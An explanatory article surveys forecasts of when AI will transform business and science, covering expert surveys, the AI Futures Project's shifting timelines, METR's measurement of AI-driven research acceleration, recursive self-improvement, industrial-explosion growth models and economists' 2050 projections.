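# Forecasts that AI will have transformed business and science by 2050

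## What it would mean for the transformation to be complete

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems for tasks that otherwise need human thought, such as writing software or planning an experiment. Forecasting its effect on business and science has become a small field. AI researchers answer surveys about when machines will match people, economists estimate the effects on growth and jobs, forecasting platforms collect predictions from anyone, and some analysts build models based on growth in computing power. The forecast dates range from the late 2020s into the next century, and many are close to 2050.

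Some of that spread is real disagreement about AI, but some arises because people use the same words to forecast different things. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) give the example of a researcher who predicts artificial general intelligence (roughly, a system that can do most economically valuable work as well as people can) by 2030, and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. Both may be right, because the researcher is forecasting when the technology will be invented and the economist is forecasting when it will change the economy.

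### Capability, adoption and effect

A forecast about AI can concern any of three events:

- an AI system becomes able to do a task (capability);
- organisations use the system for that task (adoption);
- the economy, or a branch of science, changes as a result (effect).

Years can pass between AI becoming able to do a task, companies using it for that task, and prices and jobs changing as a result. An AI system might assess a motor insurance claim as well as a trained claims handler long before any insurer lets it do so, because the insurer must first connect it to old records, satisfy a regulator and decide who is responsible for its mistakes. Even then, the price of insurance and the number of claims handlers may hardly change until most other insurers have done the same.

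In March 2026, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, gave figures for all three events in American jobs. It measured capability using a 2023 estimate of which tasks a language model could do at least twice as fast, alone or with added software, which came to 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations. It measured adoption by what people did with Claude at work, counting full automation at full weight and assistance at half, and found that use covered 33% of tasks in the same occupations. It measured effect by comparing unemployment among the most exposed workers with unemployment among workers in jobs with almost no recorded use of Claude. It found no clear difference since late 2022, although the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in exposed occupations had dropped by about 14%, a result that was barely statistically significant.

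The 94% could be quoted as evidence that AI had already transformed computing work, and the unemployment figures as evidence that it had not. The capability estimate and the adoption figure are both inexact, because the first dates from early 2023 and leaves out what later models can do, while the second leaves out every product that competes with Claude. But the gap between them also includes clear cases of tasks that AI could speed up and apparently does not, such as authorising repeat prescriptions, which Anthropic had not seen Claude do.

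Adoption is a loose word. Yalcinkaya and Bidwell (2026) define it as the decision to implement AI within workflows, processes or products, which a firm can make quickly. Diffusion is broader and covers the spread of a technology through firms, sectors and countries, including the changes they make in order to use it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor stress the difference in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), the sequel to their Knight First Amendment Institute paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors said they used AI, but that majority included doctors who used it to transcribe dictated notes. Only about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11% the year before.

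Even careful readers confuse capability with adoption. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined answer gave a 50% chance by 2047. When the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116. Sarma and colleagues say the later date requires economic deployment as well as capability, but both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap, but think some respondents may have considered adoption despite the instruction.

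### Three levels of completion

A forecast of AI's adoption or effects has to choose a threshold for when the transformation is complete, because AI has no natural end point. Economists class it as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that most of the economy uses and that leads to further inventions. Electricity is the standard example. A country can finish wiring its houses, but engineers kept finding new uses for electricity, including refrigerators, computers and electric cars. In American factories, the main productivity gains came two to four decades after electricity was first adopted. Nobody can name the year in which electricity finished transforming business.

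People mostly seem to mean one of three thresholds by "complete". The first is wide use, when about 90% of firms and research groups use AI regularly. The second is reorganised work, when most of them have rebuilt their main processes around AI. The third is near-full automation, when machines do nearly all the work that people now do for pay. The table gives one possible test of each.

| Level | Test for a firm | Test for a laboratory |
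|---|---|---|
| Wide use | Staff have used AI in their work in each of the past four weeks | Researchers have used AI in each of the past four weeks to read, write code or analyse data |
| Reorganised work | If the firm switched AI off for a week, its main process would lose more than half its output, because the old way of working has gone | AI chooses or schedules more than half of the experiments, and the laboratory has changed its staffing and equipment to suit |
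| Near-full automation | Human hours per unit of output have fallen below 5% of their 2025 level | Human hours per checked result have fallen below 5% of their 2025 level |

The differences between the levels matter more than the exact cut-offs, which are conventions, although a looser cut-off brings the date forward. A law firm passes the test for wide use if its lawyers draft letters with a chatbot, even if it bills, hires and supervises as it did in 2020. A chemistry laboratory that lets AI pick every compound to test but depends on technicians to make them would pass the test for reorganised work and still be far from automation. A company founded around AI can skip reorganisation because it has no older process to rebuild.

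Near-full automation refers to automation of the work that people do for pay now. If machines took over all of it and people moved into occupations that do not yet exist, the transformation would be complete by this measure but employment could stay high, so job figures alone would not show whether it was complete.

### "By 2050" and "around 2050"

If something is forecast to happen by 2050 and it happens in 2031, the forecast is correct, but a forecast that it would happen around 2050, perhaps between 2045 and 2055, would be wrong. People often confuse the two kinds of forecast, usually when headline writers present a deadline as an expected date.

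Whether a forecast says "by 2050" or "around 2050" can determine whether it turns out to be correct. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked researchers when AI would be able to solve a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar award. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2050. If AI solves such a problem in the 2020s, a forecast of "by 2050" will have been correct, while a forecast of "around 2050" will have been wrong by more than twenty years.

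The researchers in the survey had said neither. They had given probabilities, which take a little more care to read.

### Medians and ranges

A median date is the date by which a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance of having happened. Readers can easily mistake it for the date on which the forecaster expects the event. The 10th and 90th percentiles are the dates by which the forecaster gives the event a 10% and a 90% chance. If the forecaster judges uncertainty well, the true date should fall between those two dates 80% of the time.

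Suppose a forecaster counts reorganised work as complete when most firms and research groups have rebuilt their main processes. The forecaster gives a 10th percentile of 2032, a median of 2044 and a 90th percentile of 2080, which means a 10% chance of completion by 2032 and a 10% chance that it comes after 2080 or never. If, for simplicity, the 40 percentage points between 2044 and 2080 are spread evenly, each year adds about 1.1 points. The chance of completion by 2050 is then 50% plus about 7 points for the six years after 2044, or about 57%, but the chance of completion around 2050, between 2045 and 2055, is only about 11%.

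Forecasts need to include a probability that near-full automation will never happen. A forecaster who puts that probability at 30% has no 90th percentile date, because the chance of it happening by any given date never exceeds 70%. The forecaster can still have a median date, but reporting only the median would leave out the 30% chance that it never happens.

Group figures can also hide how unsure each forecaster was. In the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the forecasters' median date for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030. The project calculates its group figures by taking the median of each person's median, which leaves out individual uncertainty. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* adds that 90% of the same forecasters expected such AI by 2040. That figure is a share of people, not a probability, and it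 could be the same even if no one was more than 55% confident. The group's makeup also matters. Epoch AI describes the forecasters, with some simplification, as junior AI professionals of a kind common among people who work on AI safety.

The form of the question also affects the answer. Grace and colleagues gave half of their respondents fixed probabilities and asked for the years, and gave the other half fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and asked for the probabilities. For machines that beat people at every task, the median was 17 years away in the group that supplied years and 34 years away in the group that supplied probabilities. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so the survey's combined date of 2047 depends partly on the decision to weight the two equally. A five-year difference between two surveys means little when the question format can shift the median by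 17 years.

Some forecasts are conditional. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), economists forecast the American labour force participation rate (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one) in 2050, assuming that AI advances very rapidly by 2030. Their 10th to 90th percentile range was 45.5% to 61%, and they gave the assumption a 14% chance. If the range is quoted without the assumption, readers could mistake it for a prediction of what will happen.

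### Why the date is so often 2050

2050 is a round number about a generation away, which leaves time for large changes but is near enough that many readers expect to see it. Mid-century was already a common forecast a decade ago. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported that the median expert gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075.

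Sometimes 2050 serves as the date of a hoped-for outcome to plan back from, rather than as a forecast. One example is AI2050, a programme at the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences to which Eric and Wendy Schmidt have committed $125 million over five years. It asks researchers to imagine that it is 2050 and AI has turned out to be hugely beneficial, and then to work out which problems people must have solved along the way.

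In *AI Changed Work Forever in 2025*, an essay for TIME magazine, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2026) expects that by 2050 most people will direct more workers than the largest multinational companies now employ. These workers will be AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, from product design to complex experiments. This is a forecast of a rather advanced reorganisation of work, but it stops short of near-full automation because people will still decide which questions to ask and whether the results are any good.

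The prediction also covers anything that happens by 2050, so fleets of agents in 2035 would fulfil it. Brynjolfsson attaches no probability to it, and adds that the future he describes is "not inevitable", since a few firms or governments could use the same technology to concentrate power. The prediction would be awkward to check in 2050, because "most people" might mean most office workers in rich countries or most adults on Earth, and the number of agents is a poor measure when one person can start a thousand copies of a program for a trivial job. A better test would be how much of a person's former work the agents do and whether anyone has to redo it.

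Most serious forecasts fall into three groups. Some forecasters expect AI to be able to do nearly all human work well before 2050, with many expecting this by the 2030s, and they expect businesses and laboratories to change soon afterwards. Others expect large but incomplete change by 2050, with AI used almost everywhere and much work reorganised around it, but most adults still in jobs. A third group thinks organisations will absorb AI as slowly as they absorbed earlier general-purpose technologies, so the transformation will not be complete until well after 2050, if ever.

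## The case for a date well before 2050

Forecasters who think 2050 is far too late expect AI to take over programming, then AI research, then other mental work and finally physical production, with each step bringing the next one closer. If they are right, near-full automation could come in the 2030s or early 2040s. They do not usually argue that ordinary businesses will reorganise quickly, but firms that are slow to do so would face competitors run by AI from the start.

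Each step needs its own evidence. There are measurements for programming and AI research, some from inside an AI company. There is less evidence for other mental work. For physical production there are only calculations, because nobody has built a fully automated economy.

### Automating programming

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI largely automates AI research within a few years. The group's forecasting model starts with an "automated coder". An AI qualifies if a leading AI company, forced to choose, would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. A company with such an AI might still keep all its engineers.

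The group dates this milestone in three ways, using task length, coding speed-up and revenue. The task lengths come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It times skilled people on programming tasks, then estimates how long a task can be before a model fails half the time. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, that length was 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 (the model behind the original ChatGPT), 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

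Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, thinks an automated coder would need to handle tasks that take a person a year. A working year is about 2,000 hours, a little over seven doublings from 12 hours. At his estimate of four months per doubling, getting there would take about two and a half years, until mid-2028. This estimate is rough because the 12-hour figure is for a 50% success rate, while Kokotajlo requires 80%. A deeper problem is that nobody knows what task length would amount to an automated coder, or whether any finite length would, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

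They now prefer to use coding speed-up. If engineers with AI do two days' work in one, the speed-up is 2, and a speed-up of 1 means that AI makes no difference. The simplest version of the method assumes that the excess over 1 grows exponentially:

months to an automated coder = D × log₂[(target speed-up − 1) ÷ (present speed-up − 1)]

D is the number of months the excess takes to double. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's middle estimates were a current speed-up of 2, a target speed-up of 20 and a doubling time of five months. On those estimates, the excess must grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the target date at May 2028.

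The present speed-up is hard to measure, but an error in it changes the forecast date less than an error in the doubling time does. The formula gives May 2029 if the present speed-up is only 1.2, and early 2030 if the doubling time is ten months.

The figure of 1.2 is the top of the range from a METR experiment with software developers. In February, METR (2026) warned that the result was probably too low, because more and more developers were declining to take part if they had to work without AI. Self-reports are probably too high. Surveys of Anthropic's staff gave a coding speed-up of 1.25 and, seven months later, 4. METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in the company's February risk report for its sample size and the framing of its questions. Kokotajlo replies that if staff exaggerate by a constant amount, the trend is still roughly right. Anthropic's engineers were also merging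 eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

For the revenue method, the group assumes that the leading AI company's revenue rises exponentially with the capability of its models, and guesses how much a company with an automated coder would earn. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd favours revenue as a measure because it is hard for companies to game. But revenue can rise for reasons unrelated to capability, such as a company using more of its chips to serve customers.

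All three methods gave similar dates in August, and the group found this somewhat encouraging. But Kokotajlo chose the inputs to each by judgement, so the agreement may partly reflect his own expectations.

### How the dates moved in 2026

The group moved its forecasts earlier three times during the year. The table gives the medians for the automated coder, followed by the November forecast for a harder milestone, the superhuman AI researcher.

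| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland | Brendan Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| 2 April | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| 16 August | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| 10 November | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) attributed the April change mostly to faster growth in task length. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 and lowered the required task length from three years to one.

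The August medians had wide ranges. Lifland gave a 10% chance that the automated coder would arrive after October 2070, and Halstead gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after January 2050. So three months before the group's most dramatic forecast, two of its three forecasters thought even the first step might not happen by 2050.

A superhuman AI researcher is an AI that a company would give up all its human researchers to keep, even if they were the best in the world. It has to judge which experiments are worth running as well as write code. By 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all thought such an AI was likely to arrive during 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds of its arriving before 2029. In November they also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

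These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 on that assumption, and a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it. The overall chance is then 45%, so the forecaster could no longer call it likely. This is a substantial assumption, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down, and the forecasters themselves want a pause.

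### The measurement behind the November forecast

The biggest reason for the November change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff had spent eleven weeks at the company investigating whether its models were improving faster than before and how much of any speedup was due to AI.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR settled on a doubling of the pace, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the causes multiply, 80% of a doubling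 is 2^0.8, or about 1.7, which Lifland and colleagues use as the speed-up due to AI alone.

METR has confidently ruled out the obvious rival explanation, that Anthropic trained its models with more computing power, Chan and Huamani reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Other explanations are harder to dismiss. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found acceleration on three of four measures by April and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Todd also thought other causes were more plausible than AI having made Anthropic's researchers much faster. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025, but thinks AI is now the main thing sustaining it.

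Outsiders cannot check most of the reasons for that view. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR disclosed the redactions and added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The published evidence is weaker when METR includes models from all developers, since the acceleration is then only a factor of 1.4. The figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent rise look too steep, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. If 1.4 is the better figure and AI still accounts for 80% of the acceleration, AI has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.3.

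The AI Futures Project's own model is also a reason for caution. In August, the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November was under 4% even in Kokotajlo's version. A measurement that surprising may mean that either the model or the measurement is wrong. The group mostly accepted METR's figure, kept only the simulated futures that matched it, and got a median of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, but several use Anthropic's own figures, so they are not independent checks.

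METR's tests of public models are also evidence for a date well before 2050. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found fast progress in the skills that AI research needs and warned that these skills are becoming harder to measure.

### Recursive self-improvement

A one-off doubling in the pace of research would bring the later steps forward by a few years at most. The very early dates depend on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, so that each improvement speeds up the next. Alan Turing and the mathematician I. J. Good discussed the idea in the 1950s and 1960s.

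Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on the returns to research. The test in *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an overview from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, is whether doubling research effort at least doubles the quality of the algorithms when the number of chips stays the same. If it does, the same chips can run at least twice as many AI researchers, who can then produce the next doubling sooner.

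A small difference in the returns to research effort can determine whether AI progress speeds up or slows down. In a simple model, the number of AI researchers rises in line with the quality of their algorithms, nothing else limits them, and the first doubling in quality takes 12 months. If each doubling of total research effort to date yields 1.25 doublings in quality, the next three doublings in quality take about 10, 9 and 8 months. If it yields 0.8, they take about 14, 17 and 20 months.

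Past data are consistent with either answer, though 80,000 Hours thinks there is a good chance that the returns are high enough. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Oxford-based institute Forethought, estimated in March 2025 that the process would most likely compress three years of AI progress into one, and might compress ten years into one. Each year, better algorithms have roughly tripled the number of AI models that a given set of chips can run. Three years of such progress in one would turn 10 million digital workers into 270 million.

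The main objection is that researchers need computing power as well as ideas. A million AI researchers could propose a million experiments, but a company can run only as many as its chips allow. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, accounts for this limit in calculating how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working if overall progress has doubled. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment.

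The calculation has three steps:

- Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If compute normally supplies between a third and a half of progress and keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times because METR's estimate is uncertain.
- Better algorithms come from researchers' labour and from computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and experimental compute is unchanged, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or 4 to 9 times.
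- Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra's final estimate is about 10 times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits with overall progress having doubled. A survey by METR (2026) fits less well. Respondents typically estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026, and they expected this to rise to 2.5 times by March 2027. Anthropic's staff may have had much better models, they may be exaggerating, or overall progress may not have doubled.

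Those who expect a fast acceleration reply that the limits ought to be visible by now. METR found no shortage of computing power or data holding Anthropic back, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that it found no strong diminishing returns either. This is good evidence about research at twice the old pace, but much weaker evidence about ten times the old pace, when queues for chips would be longer. The AI Futures Project conceded a similar point in August, when it changed its model to allow for the time needed to train a new AI before an improved algorithm is of any use. This made very fast acceleration less likely in its forecast. METR also understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers saw signs that this might change soon.

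Even if work on algorithms brings diminishing returns, AI progress could still accelerate through spending on chips. AI companies sell the work of their models, spend the revenue on chips, and use the chips to train better models and run more of them. 80,000 Hours considers the evidence for this loop stronger than the evidence for the loop in algorithms. People who put more weight on chips and robots expect the acceleration to take 5 to 20 years instead of a few months. If it began in 2028, it would end between 2033 and 2048, so only the slowest estimate comes close to 2050.

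### From AI research to other mental work

The next step is to extend automation from AI research to the work of accountants, lawyers, managers and other scientists. Better AI researchers would presumably look for ways to make AI good at these jobs too, and companies would have strong reason to pay for it.

The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026) reported that Demis Hassabis, a leader of Google DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years. His co-founder Shane Legg sees a 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). This is a less demanding milestone, an AI that can do the mental tasks people can typically do.

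METR's measurements do not show this breadth, because they concern well-specified tasks whose results a computer can grade. METR warned that progress on messier work might not have sped up as much. Much of a manager's job is messy in this sense. A manager has to work out what a client wants, or decide which of two reasonable plans to drop, and the result may not be clear for a year. Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, wrote in August 2026 that attempts to automate his job had failed.

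Programming and AI research could therefore be unusually easy to automate. People who expect early dates reply that AI need not be good at everything at first, because a superhuman AI researcher could work on whatever was still missing. That is plausible, but it makes the third step depend heavily on the second.

### The industrial explosion

Much paid work is physical, so near-full automation also requires robots. An industrial explosion is the rapid growth in physical output that could follow once robots and automated factories can build more of themselves. Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe three stages of one in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025).

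First, AI directs human workers. It might watch a builder through a phone camera and advise on each task, and also plan the whole site. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that workers might become twice as productive and their organisations three times as productive, and that the number of manual workers might double as people leave office work. Together these changes would raise physical output about tenfold.

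Next, robots replace the human workers. American factories produce roughly a dollar of value a year for every two dollars of buildings and equipment, which suggests that automated factories could double their number in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI would shorten this to about one year, compared with the six years the world's stock of robots last took to double.

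In the last stage, very small machines build things at the atomic scale. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, and Davidson and Hadshar take this as a sign that complex machines might eventually do the same. This stage is by far the most speculative, and a date before 2050 does not depend on it.

They expect the industrial explosion to start later than the acceleration in AI research and to run more slowly. A company can copy a finished AI model millions of times, but it would need years to build millions of robots. But in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill argue that the case for self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software. One reason is that factories can multiply without new ideas, since twice as many robots with twice as many tools can make about twice as much.

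Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates the speed of this growth from American input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. Companion tables record each industry's buildings and machines. Binder replaces the workers with robots and computer chips, leaves production methods as they were in 2017, and finds the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together if they reinvested everything they made. In symbols:

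x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x is the output of each industry, Ax is the materials and services that production uses up, and Dx is the replacement of worn-out equipment. K is the equipment needed per unit of output, and g is the growth rate. The solution is the value of g at which supply equals demand in every industry.

Suppose a one-industry economy needs $1.50 of equipment for each dollar of yearly output and spends 16 cents of that dollar replacing what wears out. The remaining 84 cents, which is 56% of $1.50, buys new equipment, so the economy grows at 56% a year. Binder's growth rate for the whole American economy at current operating hours is also 0.56 a year, or a doubling about every 1.2 years.

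Binder's more technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, adds the complications one at a time. The table converts its growth rates into doubling times, and each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption | Current operating hours | Factories running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and chips cost money | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
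| Mining and energy need more equipment | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Construction and delivery take time | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the surplus | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

The headline estimate of roughly annual doubling therefore assumes that people reinvest almost everything. Ten annual doublings multiply output by 1,024. At a more familiar growth rate of 2.5% a year, output rises by 28% in ten years and takes 28 years to double. Even doubling every three years, the slowest case in the table, would increase output tenfold in a decade.

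The first doubling would take longer, because today's economy makes too few machines and too many consumer goods to grow at full speed. Binder estimates that American electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again. If AI could do all mental work by 2030 and investors immediately began building robots, generation would reach four times its present level around 2036.

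Output could grow a hundredfold without near-full automation. Binder points out that an industrial explosion needs robots in mines, factories and building sites, but does not need AI to replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters. People could still do those jobs for pay. Once the explosion had made robots abundant, the work left for people would depend on what AI could do and on whom customers wanted to deal with.

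### Building sites, mines and politics

Factories take time to build, and that delay would slow growth in an economy that could otherwise double in a year. Binder accounts for this delay. With factories running day and night, an average delay of two years before new buildings become useful would lengthen the doubling time from about 11 months to 17. Two years is a pessimistic assumption. Materials arrive throughout construction, so an average delay of two years implies about four years of work, whereas Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days.

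Mining accounts for only about 1% of output in Binder's calculation, so the result would hardly change even if copper and nickel mines needed two or three times as much equipment per tonne. Oil is a more serious constraint, because building enough equipment to quadruple the economy would use up most of what remains. Switching entirely to solar power and batteries would lengthen the doubling time to about a year and a half. Scarcity would therefore slow the explosion but not prevent it, provided that the switch happened fast enough.

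Some tasks might also resist automation and hold back everything else, as in economists' weak-link models. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, because people would move to that task from the other 19. This assumes they could learn the task and would be willing to do it.

None of these calculations shows that an industrial explosion is likely. Governments could forbid automated factories, voters could insist on human workers, or AI could stall before it can run a building site. Binder expects regulation to slow the process but not stop it, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be far richer and better armed than one that refused. He discussed how this competition makes restraint unstable in an interview with Forethought. The argument is strongest when rival powers can each build robots,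 and weaker if a few countries control the supply of advanced chips and agree on limits.

A chain of plausible steps can still be improbable as a whole. If each of the four steps has an 80% chance of happening by 2040, assuming the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all four happening by then is only 41%. Supporters of early dates can answer that the process would still finish before 2050 even if every step were delayed by several years.

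That answer works only if AI becomes able to do most mental work fairly soon. Binder's calculation starts when AI reaches that ability, and he writes that nobody knows whether this will happen in 2030 or 2050. If it happened in 2045, the first doubling of electricity generation would end in about 2049, and most of the robots would be built in the 2050s.

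## What surveys and economic models expect by 2050

Most economists expect that by 2050 AI will assist a large share of work and push some people out of the labour force, but that most adults will still have jobs. They expect the economy to grow no faster than it did in the 1950s and 1960s, which is much less dramatic than an industrial explosion. The evidence for this middle position comes from surveys of experts and from economic models, which start from assumptions about the tasks AI can do and calculate the effect on output.

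### A survey of economists

The most detailed survey is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran between October 2025 and February 2026 with Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy research), 38 superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the American public. Participants spent an average of eight hours on the questions.

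Only about 3% of the 4,866 invited experts finished the survey. The economists who finished were younger and more often European than those who did not, and just two of the 69 came from a list of especially well-known economists. Adjusting the economists' answers for experience and region made little difference.

The survey described three levels of AI capability for the end of 2030. Participants estimated the probability that a panel of experts, looking back from that date, would choose each level as the best match. An AI counted as able to do a task if it could do it about as reliably as a professional and for no more than the professional's salary, even if no one used it for that task.

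| Scenario | Software | Research | Robots | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI does half of the freelance jobs that take a person a day | AI writes good literature reviews, but people make nearly all the breakthroughs | Robots load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly | 38.6% |
| Moderate | AI does almost all freelance jobs of up to five days | Automated laboratories with human assistants make rapid but incremental advances | Robots load a dishwasher in any American home at human speed | 47.4% |
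| Rapid | No freelancer can outperform AI | AI does years of research in days, weeks or months | Robots do the dishes in any home in the world and fix the plumbing | 14.0% |

The other groups were not far off. Superforecasters gave rapid progress a 12.6% chance and the public gave it 18.1%.

### Growth and jobs in 2050

Participants then forecast the American economy, first taking everything into account and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid progress by 2030. The table gives the median forecasts overall and for rapid progress, with the 10th to 90th percentile range in brackets. Growth rates are yearly averages for 2045 to 2049. The survey didn't ask for ranges on total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

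| Forecast for 2050 | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in output, overall | 2.5% (0.4 to 5.0) | 3.0% (1.2 to 5.3) | 2.5% (1.0 to 5.0) |
| Growth in output, rapid progress | 3.5% (1.0 to 7.0) | 5.3% (2.3 to 9.3) | 4.0% (1.0 to 7.0) |
| TFP growth, overall | 1.5% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| TFP growth, rapid progress | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| Labour force participation, overall | 58.3% (50.0 to 65.0) | 59.7% (53.7 to 65.0) | 58.2% (52.0 to 64.0) |
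| Labour force participation, rapid progress | 55.0% (45.5 to 61.0) | 54.0% (45.7 to 61.3) | 54.6% (46.8 to 63.0) |

For comparison, output grew by about 2.4% a year in the five years to 2025, TFP grew by about 1%, and the participation rate was 62.6% at the start of 2025. The economists' overall forecast implies that the economy would be about 1.9 times as large in 2050 as in 2025, or about 2.3 times as large with rapid progress. In the slowest version of Binder's industrial explosion, output would increase tenfold in a decade.

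Part of the fall in participation is due to an ageing population rather than AI. The economists expected a rate of 59.2% in 2050 even if AI progress was slow. The gap between that and 55% is 4.2 percentage points, or roughly 10 million people.

The economists expected workers to use generative AI, which produces text, images or code, in 40% of working hours by 2050, up from about 3% in 2024. With rapid progress, they expected 62%. These figures suggest wide use and probably a good deal of reorganised work, though nobody asked the economists whether firms would have rebuilt their processes.

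The economists' forecasts are far from near-full automation, which would require human hours per unit of output to fall below 5% of their 2025 level. Under rapid progress, they expected output per hour to grow by 3.2% a year until 2030 and by 4% a year around 2050. If growth rises steadily between those dates, output per hour in 2050 will be about 2.4 times its 2025 level, and a unit of output will take about 41% as many human hours. Getting below 5% by then would take growth of almost 13% a year for 25 years. The comparison is rough, because machines could take over nearly all of today's work without output per hour rising that much, if people moved into new services in which productivity hardly grew.

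The forecasts for rapid progress are hard to reconcile with the scenario. In it, by 2030, affordable robots would do the most dexterous factory work without supervision, and AI agents would run publishing companies as well as highly competent chief executives do. Yet the economists' median forecast is that in 2050 the economy would be growing only one percentage point faster than it otherwise would. They expected a muted effect mainly because electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, but also because of an ageing population and shortages of energy and chips. But if Binder's calculation is even roughly right, growth of 3.5% would mean that people or governments had mostly chosen not to let robots build more robots.

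Some participants may not have taken the scenario literally. Those whose written explanations departed from it usually assumed faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics. The survey also displayed past growth rates prominently beside each question, and the researchers suspect this kept the forecasts too close to those rates.

### The scenarios in late 2026

Parts of the slow scenario were already out of date when the survey closed. In that scenario, AI does about half of day-long software jobs by the end of 2030. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded about half the time on METR's 12-hour programming tasks, though these are tidier than most freelance work. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), the programmer Jarred Sumner described converting about 535,000 lines of code to another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. That is well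 beyond anything in the slow scenario, but one success does not show that AI can do almost all five-day jobs, as the moderate scenario requires.

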